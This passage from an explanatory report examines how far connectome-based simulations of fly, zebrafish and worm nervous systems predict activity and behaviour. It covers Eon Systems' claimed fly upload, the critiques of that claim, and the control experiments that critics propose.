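The voltage follows the drive slowly (first equation), and the drive itself fades within a few milliseconds (second equation). When another neuron fires, its signal arrives 1.8 milliseconds later. The signal raises *g* by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two neurons if the sending neuron is excitatory, and lowers it by the same amount if the sending neuron is inhibitory. When *u* reaches 7 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to its resting voltage and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

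Most of these values come from earlier measurements and models of fly neurons. Shiu and colleagues fitted only the 0.275. They chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9 at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 is a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube.

One neuron needs about 162 synapses onto another to make it fire with a single spike, because the drive from the spike fades before the voltage can rise to match it. With 26 synapses, the initial drive is 26 × 0.275, or 7.15 millivolts, which is above the threshold, but the voltage peaks about 9 milliseconds later at only 16% of that, or 1.1 millivolts. Repeated spikes add up, so fewer synapses are needed. At a steady 100 spikes a second, each synapse contributes an average drive of 0.275 × 100 × 0.005, or about 0.14 millivolts, so about 51 synapses are enough.

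The same arithmetic shows why a simulation can do better than counting synapses. Touch-sensitive neurons in a fly's antennae make the fly groom its antennae, partly through a neuron called aBN1. One group of these neurons, JO-CE, has 103 synapses onto aBN1, and another, JO-F, has 78. At 100 spikes a second, JO-CE would supply a drive of about 14 millivolts and JO-F about 11, so either group should make aBN1 fire.

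The full simulation predicted that only JO-CE would activate aBN1, and in living flies only JO-CE activated it strongly. The proposed explanation is that JO-F also excites three neurons that seem to inhibit aBN1. When the team silenced those three in the simulation, JO-F could activate aBN1. Nobody has silenced them in a fly, so the explanation is still a prediction.

### How many of its predictions held?

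Most of the tests concerned feeding. A hungry fly extends its proboscis when it tastes sugar, and FlyWire's map contains the whole circuit for this response, from taste neurons to motor neurons. Shiu and colleagues activated 106 cell types one at a time, both in the simulation and in flies. The simulation predicted that 11 of them would lift the proboscis, and 10 did so in flies. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but four of them also lifted the proboscis.

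The simulation's predictions were 95% correct, but few neurons have this effect, so guessing "no" every time would have been 87% correct. More impressively, the simulation found 10 of the 14 cell types that have the effect, with only one false alarm.

The simulation also predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e suppresses feeding, though less than bitter-sensing neurons do. Earlier work had suggested that Ir94e neurons attract flies to low levels of salt. When the team activated the Ir94e neurons with light in real flies, fewer flies extended the proboscis to weak sugar water, but strong sugar water still triggered the response. Activating the bitter-sensing neurons stopped the response to both.

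Altogether, Shiu and colleagues could test 164 predictions, and 91% agreed with experiments. Without the 106 cell types from the screen, the figure is 84%, which is probably the better guide because it includes fewer easy negatives. Nearly all the predictions concern whether a neuron responds or matters for a behaviour. The team does not expect the simulated firing rates to be accurate.

Some of the failures have a clear cause. In real flies, activating a neuron called Phantom extends the proboscis. Phantom is probably inhibitory, and it may work by silencing another inhibitory neuron that normally suppresses the feeding circuit. No neuron in the simulation fires unless something drives it, so Phantom had nothing to silence. Another neuron, Usnea, affected feeding in flies but not in the simulation. It seems to depend on signals called neuropeptides, which the simulation leaves out. Blocking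 an enzyme that flies need to make neuropeptides had the same effect as silencing Usnea.

Changing the fitted number by 30% in either direction lowered the accuracy only to 85% or 88%. Whether connections excite or inhibit mattered more. Glutamate can do either in flies, but in the simulation it only inhibits. When the team made it excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the false-alarm rate in the screen rose from 1% to 16%.

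This simulation comes close to a "minimal brain emulation", but it gives all neurons the same properties regardless of cell type. The review *Connectomes* calls such a simulation "a twin of the wiring, run under assumed dynamics in a single state".

### Training the values that the map leaves out

Another approach is to keep the wiring fixed and have a computer find the properties missing from the wiring diagram. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, did this for the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The circuit repeats for each point in the fly's view, so they pieced together one copy from partial maps and tiled it 721 times. The model has 64 cell types, 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

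The model has 734 adjustable values: a resting voltage and a response time for each cell type, and the strength of a single synapse for each pair of types that connect. Without the map, there would have been more than a million. Lappalainen and colleagues trained these values with standard deep-learning methods until the model could estimate the motion in video clips. A small extra network computed the estimate from the simulated neurons' activity. It received that activity at only one instant, so it couldn't detect motion by itself, and the simulated neurons had to do so.

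The training used no recordings from flies, so the team could use them as a test. The team trained 50 versions from different starting points, because training can end with different values each time, and compared the ten best with 26 earlier studies.

Experiments had shown whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light getting brighter or darker, and the models' typical prediction was right for all 32. The models also identified the fly's best-known motion detectors, T4 and T5 neurons. T4 neurons respond to moving bright edges and T5 neurons to moving dark ones, each in one of four directions. The cells that supply their main input have no preferred direction. One clear error was that the models predicted the opposite of Tm4 cells' real response to a brief flash.

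To find out what the predictions depended on, the team removed some of the information and repeated the work.

| What the model had | Brighter or darker | Whether a motion detector prefers a direction | Which direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring, trained values | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Full wiring, random values | Accurate | Poor | Poor |
| Connections and their signs but no synapse counts, trained values | Accurate | Accurate | Poor |
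| Only which cell types connect, trained values | Poor | Poor | Poor |

So the wiring and the signs were enough to predict whether a cell prefers light or dark, even with random values for everything else. Predicting its response to motion required both the detailed wiring and the training. This part of the fly brain suits the method unusually well because researchers already knew what the circuit computes. For most of the brain, researchers don't know what task to train a model on.

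### A walking rhythm from random neurons

A fly can walk without its head, so the nerve cord must be able to produce the stepping rhythm by itself. A circuit that turns a steady signal into a rhythm is called a central pattern generator, and nobody had identified the one for walking in any animal. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) looked for the fly's circuit in maps of the nerve cord.

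Their main model contains 4,604 neurons that control the front legs of a male fly. Instead of training the model, the team drew each neuron's threshold, sensitivity, maximum firing rate and response time at random from realistic ranges, and ran the simulation repeatedly with new draws. A result that keeps appearing whatever the values probably comes from the wiring. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* reports that Bing Brunton, who co-led the work, at first thought the proposal was a terrible idea that would never work.

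The team sent a constant signal through each of 933 excitatory descending neurons, and only 37 produced a strong rhythm in the leg's motor neurons. One of these was DNg100, also called BDN2, which had already made headless flies walk in the halting study. To find the cells that generate the rhythm, the team removed neurons from the simulation one by one and put a neuron back only if the rhythm stopped without it.

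In 62% of 1,024 attempts, the same three neurons, E1, E2 and I1, remained. DNg100 excites E1, which excites E2, which excites I1. After a short delay, I1 inhibits E1 and E2. Once they stop firing, I1 loses its input and stops too, and the signal from DNg100 starts the cycle again. With the map of a female's nerve cord, the most common result was a circuit of four neurons that also included E1 and E2.

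Two of the simulation's predictions held in headless flies. Stronger light on DNg100 made them step faster, and activating DNb08, a descending neuron whose function nobody had studied, made them wave their legs rhythmically. The simulation's central prediction, that DNg100 can't produce a rhythm without E1 or E2, is still untested because the fly strains needed to test it don't exist yet.

The rhythm persisted when the strength of each connection was randomly changed by up to about 10%. Pugliese and colleagues consider this close to the uncertainty in the maps, though the comparison of FlyWire with the hemibrain suggested that mapping errors alone can change a connection by 30%. Two separately made maps gave nearly the same circuit, which is better evidence that the result does not depend on mapping errors. The simulated rhythm also roughly matched the 7 to 15 steps a second of a walking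 fly, but this is weak evidence about the wiring, because the speed depended on the range of response times the team chose.

The simulation produced only part of the walking pattern. Several muscles that a fly probably uses for walking stayed inactive or had no rhythm, and the left and right legs did not coordinate, even though the simulation included neurons that link the two sides.

A second team, led by Salil Bidaye, started from experiments with headless flies. *Central versus peripheral neural control of a coordinated walking pattern in Drosophila* gives evidence that each leg has its own rhythm generator. The team then searched the map for neurons that receive signals from several walking commands, and found a circuit of five. According to The Transmitter, only one of the five is among the three neurons from the simulation, and two are in the circuit that DNb08 drives. Bidaye's circuit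 also includes a route by which one leg could inhibit the opposite leg, which might explain how the two alternate. The two teams seem to have found overlapping parts of a larger circuit. Pugliese and colleagues suggest that some of the missing coordination may come from the feedback of moving legs, which a model without a body can't include.

### Why the same wiring can behave differently

A wiring diagram doesn't show how easily each neuron fires. In the grooming example, JO-F alone would give aBN1 a drive of about 11 millivolts. With the same synapses, aBN1 would fire if its threshold were 7 millivolts but never if it were 12. A modeller has to guess or fit many such values for each neuron, and several combinations may match what is known equally well.

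Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this question with pairs of artificial networks. One network, the teacher, represents the brain. The other, the student, has the same connections but different neuron and synapse properties, and is trained to perform the teacher's task. They found that a student can often perform the task even though its neurons' activity differs from the teacher's. When the student also had to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of its other neurons usually became similar to the teacher's too. Their theory can also indicate which neurons would be most useful to record.

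T4c neurons in the fly respond to upward motion, but only some of the 50 trained versions of the fly vision model reproduced this. In one group T4c preferred upward motion, in another it preferred downward motion, and in a third it had no preference. The first two groups were almost equally good at the task, with average errors of 5.297 and 5.316, so performance alone would hardly distinguish them. In the downward group, two of the cells that inhibit T4c, Mi4 and Mi9, had swapped their responses to light and dark. Recording from T4c is enough to rule out that group, which also settles how Mi4 and Mi9 behave without anyone recording from them.

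Brains may be easier to predict from their wiring than networks in general, because most pairs of neurons in a brain aren't connected. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They treated one network as the brain and trained a copy that had the same connections but wasn't given their strengths. The typical correlation between the activity of corresponding neurons was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. Giving the copy rough estimates of the connection strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 in every case. These results are encouraging for the fly, where fewer than 1% of the possible connections exist. But the test was easier than modelling a real brain, because the artificial "brain" and its copy used the same kind of simple neuron.

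Fitting a model to recordings made in one condition may also not be enough. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) points out that neurons with very different internal properties can behave alike on their own and still respond unpredictably to the same change. A model fitted to a well-fed, resting animal could therefore make wrong predictions once the animal is hungry.

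Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same fly wiring diagram. Some analyses find short paths between almost any two neurons, which suggests that signals could spread through the whole brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* models activity with linear equations and finds many small groups of neurons that work almost independently. It concludes that researchers will have to stimulate neurons and measure how far the effects travel.

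### Is it really the wiring that makes a model work?

A common way to test whether the wiring matters is to scramble it and see whether the model gets worse. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in one of 100 simulations, compared with all 100 with the real map. This is strong evidence that the connections matter. But the team had chosen their fitted number to make sugar activate MN9 in the real network, and they used the same number for the shuffled networks. Some of the shuffled networks might have done better with a number fitted to them.

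*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) found that an unfair comparison can make real wiring look better than random wiring. In the fly vision model, the real wiring learned faster than a random network when both started from values already trained on the real wiring, but not when both started from the same random values. An apparent difference in activity also disappeared when the control network kept each neuron's number of connections but shuffled its partners. These runs lasted at most ten training steps and measured learning rather than agreement with real neurons, so they don't contradict the matches with recordings. They do show that doing well on a task is weak evidence that the wiring is responsible.

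*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) extended the test to three fly circuits and found that the answer depended on the circuit. One model, of the mushroom body, learns to associate smells with reward or punishment. Keeping the dopamine neurons for reward separate from those for punishment improved its learning under all three methods Liu used to compare the networks. The separation made no clear difference with some settings of the unknown values, but mixing the neurons was not clearly better with any setting. The result was less stable for the wiring from the Kenyon cells to the region's output neurons. This wiring beat a shuffled version by 9 percentage points when Liu tuned each network separately, but lost by 9 points when Liu allowed only values that agreed with measurements from real flies.

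The result depended on which kind of Kenyon cell was active. Imaging suggests that about 44% of the active cells belong to one subtype, and with that share, the model with the real wiring did not learn at all. Real flies do learn, so Liu concludes that the model is inadequate and that the result is not evidence against the fly's wiring. Without the imaging measurements, comparing networks with each other would not have revealed this problem.

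### Forecasting a fish's brain activity

For the larval zebrafish, researchers have tried to predict neural activity from recordings of nearly the whole brain, without a wiring diagram. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a standard test based on a two-hour calcium recording of 71,721 neurons in one fish. The fish's head was fixed, but it could move its tail in response to moving patterns, flashes and other scenes. A model receives either about four seconds or about four minutes of activity and has to predict the next 30 seconds for every neuron.

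Lueckmann and colleagues compared several models with two simple guesses: that each neuron would stay at its recent average, or that it would respond as it did the last few times the fish saw the same thing. Most models beat both guesses, though sometimes only slightly. Given four seconds of activity, fewer than half of the runs beat the second guess at the end of the 30-second forecast. The best model for these short inputs worked directly on the three-dimensional video of the brain.

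The other models worked from a separate activity trace for each neuron. Among these, models that combined information from many neurons did not clearly outperform those that predicted each neuron from its own past. This is odd, because neurons in a brain constantly affect one another. The models may be failing to use information that is in the recording. The recording may also be too slow to contain much of that information, since it has only about one frame a second and signals pass between neurons in milliseconds.

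In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote and repeatedly revised forecasting programs for the benchmark. The best program beat all the original models except when predicting a single frame ahead. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) uses spikes estimated from other zebrafish recordings and reports an average error below 0.02 in the probability that a neuron fires in the next step. This error is hard to judge by itself because, if neurons are silent most of the time, a model that always predicted silence could also have a small error.

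Nobody knows how accurate a forecast could get. Some of the brain's activity is random, and some depends on things the microscope doesn't record, such as neuromodulators or what the fish smells, so even a perfect model would make errors. Zanichelli and colleagues think the main difficulty is that such models need so much data, when two hours from one fish is already an exceptional recording. They also describe a much smaller model that used the wiring and did match recordings, but it covers only the circuit that controls a zebrafish's eye movements.

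The same laboratories are mapping the wiring of the ZAPBench fish, and Lueckmann and colleagues plan for future models to use it. Researchers could then train the same forecasting model with the real wiring, with a rewired control and with no wiring, and measure how much the real wiring improves predictions of activity across a whole vertebrate brain.

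## Do simulated flies with simulated bodies show that a brain has been copied?

In 2026, several groups connected models of the fly's nervous system to simulated bodies, and one company announced that it had uploaded a fly. A simulated fly's lifelike movement can come from the simulated body and the software that controls it rather than from the brain model. In that case, a video of the fly walking, cleaning itself and eating provides little evidence about the brain model, even though it is far more persuasive than a list of firing neurons.

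### Bodies that can walk without a brain

Most of these flies use one of two bodies. NeuroMechFly, developed at EPFL in Lausanne, has 87 joints and takes its shape from an X-ray scan of a real fly. *NeuroMechFly v2, simulating embodied sensorimotor control in adult Drosophila* (Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues, 2024) added simulated vision and smell. The other body, flybody (Vaxenburg and colleagues, 2025), can fly as well as walk. Both run in MuJoCo, a physics program that calculates forces, joint movements and contact with the ground.

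Each body needs a controller to move its joints. NeuroMechFly's usual controller is engineered, with linked oscillators that set the legs' stepping rhythm and reflexes that help a leg when it stumbles or gets stuck. Flybody's walking controller is an artificial neural network trained to copy the recorded movements of real flies. According to *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), this network receives 741 numbers at each moment, 455 of which describe the path the body should follow. The network turns that path into 59 commands, mostly for joints. In flight, a separate generator beats the wings and the network only adjusts the beat.

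Either body can therefore walk with no brain model attached, as long as something supplies a speed and a direction.

### What Eon Systems connected

In early March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a simulated fly. The fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. The company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

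Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how it worked. The company had joined three published models: the whole-brain simulation by Shiu and colleagues (Shiu now works at Eon), the vision model by Lappalainen and colleagues, and NeuroMechFly. When the body touches sugar or virtual dust, software activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and software converts the activity of a few neurons into commands for the body. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what it senses, and the cycle repeats. Eon notes that this cycle may be too slow for some behaviours.

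Eon's model uses only a few of the fly's roughly 1,300 descending neurons. DNa01 and DNa02 control turning, oDN1 controls forward speed, and another small group triggers grooming. The motor neuron MN9 triggers feeding. Eon's team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body, and calls these choices "somewhat" arbitrary. The choice of oDN1 is an example, since Sapkal and colleagues found that flies still walk at normal speed when it is switched off.

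The model has no nerve cord, so it lacks the circuits that move a fly's legs. Instead, slightly modified NeuroMechFly controllers, trained to imitate walking flies, coordinate the six legs, and the brain model only sets speed and direction. The vision model passes its activity to the brain model, but Eon calls this activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the simulated fly does.

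Eon compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. That is reasonable for predicting where a fly goes, but a short script that sent "walk", "turn", "groom" and "feed" commands at the right moments could probably produce much the same video. The brain model contributes the timing of those commands, which Shiu and colleagues' simulation could already provide for feeding and grooming without a body.

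Andregg wrote that the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy". Co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross, in a post excerpted by Human Progress, put the earlier, bodiless model's accuracy at 95%. Both numbers match Shiu and colleagues' results for the bodiless simulation, 91% for all its tested predictions and 95% for the feeding screen alone, so neither measures how well the embodied fly behaves. Gizmodo later presented the 95% as the accuracy with which the virtual neurons' firing matched that of a real brain, which Shiu and colleagues don't expect of their simulation.

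Nemitz (2026), in *Startup Eon Systems demonstrates first multi-behavioral brain emulation*, repeated the claim that the fly was "not an animated model or an agent based on reinforcement learning". The claim is partly fair because nobody had trained the brain model as a whole, but trained controllers moved the legs.

Eon's technical post is much more cautious than its announcement. It says that hunger, learning, hormones and other internal states are largely missing, that the fly has only a handful of behaviours, and that the results don't yet prove that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu said the simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. "Embodied model" fits better, because Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026), in *The embodied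 brain*, reserve "digital twin" for a model of a particular animal that researchers keep updating with measurements from that animal, which Eon has not done.

Some of the strongest objections came from people who want emulation to succeed. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* asks the field to agree on definitions and on tests of success before anyone announces an upload. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that many fly neuroscientists had thought this goal was decades away, and that a video is not enough to show otherwise. Outsiders also couldn't check the claim. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had published code for the brain model but not for the new part, its link to the body.

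### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, a University of Washington team made a simulated fly walk using the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and no legs (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026, *The digital sphinx*). The team gave the connectome fixed connection strengths and linked it to the fly's body with two artificial networks. One passed information from the body to the worm's neurons, and the other turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The team trained these two networks by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when the body moved like a real fly, and the simulated fly walked convincingly.

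Brunton and colleagues argue that the trained networks had done all the learning, and that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's. They didn't test this, and a reviewer for the journal *eLife* asked them to. Another reviewer noted that worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the trained networks may have found a real rhythm in the worm's wiring and used it to drive the legs. A third said that everyone knew in advance that this model was absurd, and asked whether anyone could have told from the results if the brain mattered had it been a fly's.

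The comparison with Eon's fly isn't exact. The Transmitter reported that Eon, too, had used reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon says it set the links from brain to body by hand. The sphinx therefore doesn't show that Eon's brain model did nothing, only that realistic walking is very weak evidence about the brain when another part of the system has learned to walk. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, told The Transmitter that any random network might produce a walking fly if it were connected to NeuroMechFly the way Eon's model was.

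These objections suggest four controls for any claim that a connectome controls a body:

- Replace the brain with a rewired control, which has the same connection counts and signs but shuffled partners, and give it the same links to the body.
- Hold the brain's output at a constant value, to see how much the body and its controller can do by themselves.
- Replay the commands from a successful run while ignoring the senses. If the fly still succeeds, it wasn't using them.
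- Remove a group of neurons and compare the effect both with real flies and with removing an equal number of random neurons.

Few public demonstrations include any of these. After the male fly's map came out in September 2026, people posted videos of its brain playing *Doom*, *Minecraft* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. For *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked for the code and found that most of the projects he could inspect had no complete loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the *Beat Saber* fly said it was overtrained on one track and couldn't play others, so it made little use of what it saw.

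### Does real wiring learn to walk better?

Jin and colleagues did compare the fly's wiring with alternatives. In February 2026, they presented FlyGM, a controller for flybody with one unit for each neuron in FlyWire's map. Each unit holds 32 numbers instead of producing spikes, and updates them using the numbers of the units that connect to it. The connections stay fixed, while training adjusts how the units respond and how the network takes in sensory input and moves the body. The team first trained FlyGM to copy flybody's existing controller, then improved it with reinforcement learning.

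FlyGM learned faster than the alternatives and followed its target direction more closely. In the sharpest turn compared across networks, its average error was 8.3 degrees, compared with 13.6 for a rewired network and 13.9 for a standard network without the fly's wiring. A completely random graph failed, with an error of 125 degrees. The rewired network also learned the task, but less well. In slow, straight walking, its error was 7.8 degrees, compared with 5.0 for the real wiring.

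The comparison was biased in favour of the real wiring, because FlyGM used synapse counts and signs while the rewired network treated every connection as equal. When Jin and colleagues removed counts and signs from FlyGM too, its error in the sharp turn rose to 11.0 degrees. This was still lower than the rewired network's 13.6 degrees, but FlyGM's advantage fell by about half.

FlyGM also treats glutamate as excitatory, a choice that made Shiu and colleagues' simulation much less accurate. The simulated fly still walks, presumably because training compensates. FlyGM is a promising way to design a controller, but it isn't a model of how a fly's brain produces walking. *FlyCNS* (Zhang, Lin and Lu, 2026) uses even less fly data, taking one ratio from BANC's wiring to help a simulated four-legged robot ration the signals to and from its legs.

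### Running a connectome without training it

If training can hide what the wiring does, one solution is not to train anything. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned BANC into a network of 172,433 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and kept every value from Shiu and colleagues' model. (The total is higher than BANC's official count partly because it includes 6,404 cells labelled as non-neuronal, which hardly ever fire.)

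Before adding a body, the team tested 15 pathways whose function was already known from experiments. They wrote down the criteria in advance and also ran each test on a rewired control. Seven pathways passed. Sugar neurons activated MN9, for instance, and bitter neurons suppressed that response. Cells that detect approaching objects activated the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers emergency take-off. DNg12, which makes flies groom with their front legs, activated the motor neurons of those legs.

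Four pathways failed, and another four worked only partly or with help. The giant fibre should make the fly jump by activating a motor neuron, but the map has only 13 chemical synapses between the two cells, counting both sides of the body. In real flies, an electrical synapse also connects them. When the team added a connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side, the pathway worked.

Minnick and colleagues conclude from these tests that a pathway works if it supplies at least about 2% of its target's input. Sugar neurons, through the cells they excite, supply 7.6% of MN9's input. Taste neurons on the legs supply 0.02% by the same measure, and had no effect. The rule could be a useful first check on a wiring diagram, but the threshold is rough, because the failures below it all supplied 0.03% or less, except for the giant fibre's output at 0.5%. In the model's equations, a pathway's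 effect also depends on its number of synapses and how often the sending neuron fires, not on its share of the input, so the threshold should differ for neurons with many more or fewer synapses. Minnick and colleagues accept that the threshold depends on the model's settings, and propose testing the rule in flies.

Two of the seven passes, both for steering neurons, are also questionable. A real fly turns towards the side on which DNa02 is active, partly because DNa02 shortens the strides of the legs on that side. In the simulation, DNa02 increased the drive to those legs. In the simulated body, a stronger drive lengthens the strides and turns the fly the wrong way. The result still counted as a pass because the team had chosen a stronger drive on that side as the criterion. Another steering neuron type, PFL3, passed with the same result.

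This is probably because the network is silent until something activates it, so a neuron has no activity to reduce. When the team added random background activity, DNa02 did reduce the drive on its own side, but by slightly too little to meet their threshold. In the simulated body, with the smell neurons active, activating DNa01 on either side turned the fly the right way. Activating DNa02 on both sides at once still made the fly speed up, whereas real flies slow down.

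### From brain activity to steering

Minnick and colleagues then put the network into NeuroMechFly. Every 50 milliseconds, one fixed rule converts smells and approaching objects into activity in sensory neurons. Another converts the network's output into walking. NeuroMechFly's own controller produces the steps, and the activity of the leg motor neurons sets the step size.

The software steers the fly by smell. It compares the odour on the two sides of the head and slows the legs on the side where the odour is stronger, which turns the fly towards the source. The strength of the turn depends on the valence, which is the activity of the mushroom body output neurons that promote approach minus the activity of those that promote avoidance. If the valence is negative, the fly turns away.

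Twenty simulated flies, each with different random input, searched nine arenas for 32 odour sources. They reached an average of 95% of the sources with the real wiring, 18% with a rewired control and 11% with the mushroom body removed. The team also replayed the leg commands from successful runs, starting the fly at a slightly different angle and ignoring the network. The replays reached 2% of the sources, so the flies depended on their senses. In a smaller arena with three sources, flies without the mushroom body reached none, while flies missing the same number of randomly chosen neurons reached an average of 2.55.

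This is a much better set of controls than Eon published. But in the same smaller arena, when the team fixed the valence at a constant 1.44, the fly without a mushroom body found all three sources every time, and the rewired fly found 2.55 on average. The mushroom body therefore contributed little beyond a number of about the right size. That number also barely changed between runs, as the mushroom body's average output in each of the 180 runs was between 153.7 and 154.9 spikes per step. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that their software computes the turn, and that their results don't show the connectome doing so.

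In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt this system from its description to find out what produced the navigation. The table gives the average number of sources reached, out of 32.

| Condition | Minnick and colleagues | Muñoz Arias's version |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.25 | 22.8 |
| Rewired | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Mushroom body removed | 3.45 | 2.7 |
| Random walk | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Real wiring, odour-steering rule off | not tested | 1.9 |
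| Real wiring, valence fixed at 1 | not tested | 23.5 |
| Rewired, valence fixed at 1 | not tested | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body removed, valence fixed at 1 | not tested | 24.8 |

Without the odour rule, the real wiring did no better than a random walk. With the rule and a constant valence, all three networks navigated about equally well. The rebuilt version reached only 71% of the sources, short of the standard Muñoz Arias had set for a faithful copy, and he had to guess details such as the arena layouts. But the results with a constant valence agree with those from the original.

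The original rewired control was therefore sound but tested less than it seemed to. Scrambling the wiring reduced the valence from 1.41 to 0.11, mainly because hardly any activity reached the mushroom body. This doesn't show that the fly's wiring contains a circuit for finding food, because a rewired control can only test the part of a behaviour that passes through the network.

### Learning to avoid a smell

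The learning experiment has a similar strength and weakness. In real flies, dopamine can weaken the synapses between Kenyon cells and the mushroom body's output neurons, which makes the fly avoid a smell that came with punishment. Minnick and colleagues gave some of these synapses in their simulation a similar rule and supplied the punishment signal themselves. Before training, all 20 simulated flies walked to the odour source. After six training sessions, they all turned away from it. Activity in the output neurons for approach had fallen from 103 spikes per step to 37, while activity in those for avoidance had barely changed, so the valence became negative.

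In the original network, this wasn't really learning about the smell, because punishment without any odour had almost the same effect as punishment with one. About 68% of the Kenyon cells responded to either of two test odours, compared with 5% to 10% in a real fly, and 67% kept firing even with no odour. The likely cause was a group of excitatory neurons in the first stage of the smell system. These neurons act largely through electrical synapses in flies, but the model treated all their chemical synapses as full-strength excitation, which created a loop that kept itself active.

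The team reduced the output of these neurons to 15%, the largest value that met two criteria fixed beforehand: a realistic share of Kenyon cells was active, and two odours remained distinct. The typical share of active cells fell to about 7%. Pairing the odour with punishment then stopped all 20 flies from approaching, while punishment alone stopped none. The wiring can support a simple form of learned avoidance when one class of synapse is adjusted, but the hand-written steering rule still turns the changed valence into movement. When the team used the total activity of the output neurons instead of the balance between approach and avoidance, and let all the synapses from the Kenyon cells change, 19 of 20 trained flies still went to the odour.

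### What remains without the added rules

Muñoz Arias also built his own embodied flies, from both BANC and the male map. Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, wrote most of the simulation and analysis software. He labelled every engineered part and gave each one an off switch, to see what the wiring could do alone.

It could control some simple movements. Sugar made the fly extend its feeding tube in all five runs with each map. When something pushed on a leg joint, the leg's sensors activated motor neurons that resisted the push. To test how far this reflex depended on the muscles, Muñoz Arias replaced them with springs, electric motors and other devices, in 20 arrangements for each map. The reflex still worked in 39 of the 40 cases. An electric motor is very different from a fly's muscle, so this suggests the reflex comes mostly from the wiring.

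Neither network could make the body walk on six legs or even hold it up. The leg circuits produced a rhythm only in the simpler, non-spiking kind of model from Pugliese and colleagues, and the legs still didn't coordinate. In flight, spikes from the simulated motor neurons could power the wings, but the fly tipped over within a third of a second. Only flybody's trained flight controller kept the fly in the air, although the connectome could determine when it turned. Without the hand-written odour rule, the flies reached only 4 or 5 of the 32 odour sources, and replaying their commands while ignoring sensory input worked about as well.

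Missing electrical synapses and neuromodulators, or faults in the simulated bodies, could explain these failures. Muñoz Arias cites two other 2026 projects that put whole fly connectomes into bodies, one by Amandeep and one by Aldunate Rodríguez. Aldunate Rodríguez catalogues which behaviours appear and which don't.

His more selective rewired controls also indicate how exact a copy needs to be. When he shuffled connections only among neurons of the same type, sugar still activated MN9, so feeding didn't depend on which particular cells of each type were connected. Shuffling the synapse counts almost abolished the response. The leg reflex depended on the exact partners as well, at least in the tests sensitive enough to detect a difference.

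Simulations using the two maps also gave different results. An approaching object triggered the take-off signal in every run with the male map and in none with BANC, whose left visual system is incomplete. Other differences could come from sex, individual variation or mapping errors. To show that a *particular* fly's brain had been copied, researchers would have to compare the simulation with that same fly's behaviour, and none of these studies did so.

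## Why has the worm with 302 neurons not been emulated?

Sceptics about emulation usually point to the roundworm *C. elegans*, which is much simpler than the fly. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since 1986. As Schons describes the sceptics' argument, there is still no convincing digital worm, so there is little hope of copying anything bigger.

For most of that time, the wiring diagram was almost the only data modellers had on the whole nervous system. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reported the first large set of measurements of how the worm's neurons affect one another. Predictions from the wiring diagram matched these measurements poorly. The worm is therefore good evidence that a wiring diagram isn't enough for emulation, but much weaker evidence that emulation is impossible.

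### A diagram made from five worms

John White and his colleagues took about 15 years to make the 1986 diagram. They tried to use a computer, but it had only 64 kilobytes of memory, so they traced the neurons on printed electron microscope images with coloured pens. White's team found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 electrical junctions and 2,000 connections to muscles, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

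The images came from five animals, including a larva and a male, so the diagram doesn't show any one worm. It also had a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly, which *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009) addressed with new reconstructions. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms. The pairs of neurons that touch each other are mostly the same in every worm, but 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. Nobody knows how much this variation matters for a simulation.

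### What OpenWorm has delivered

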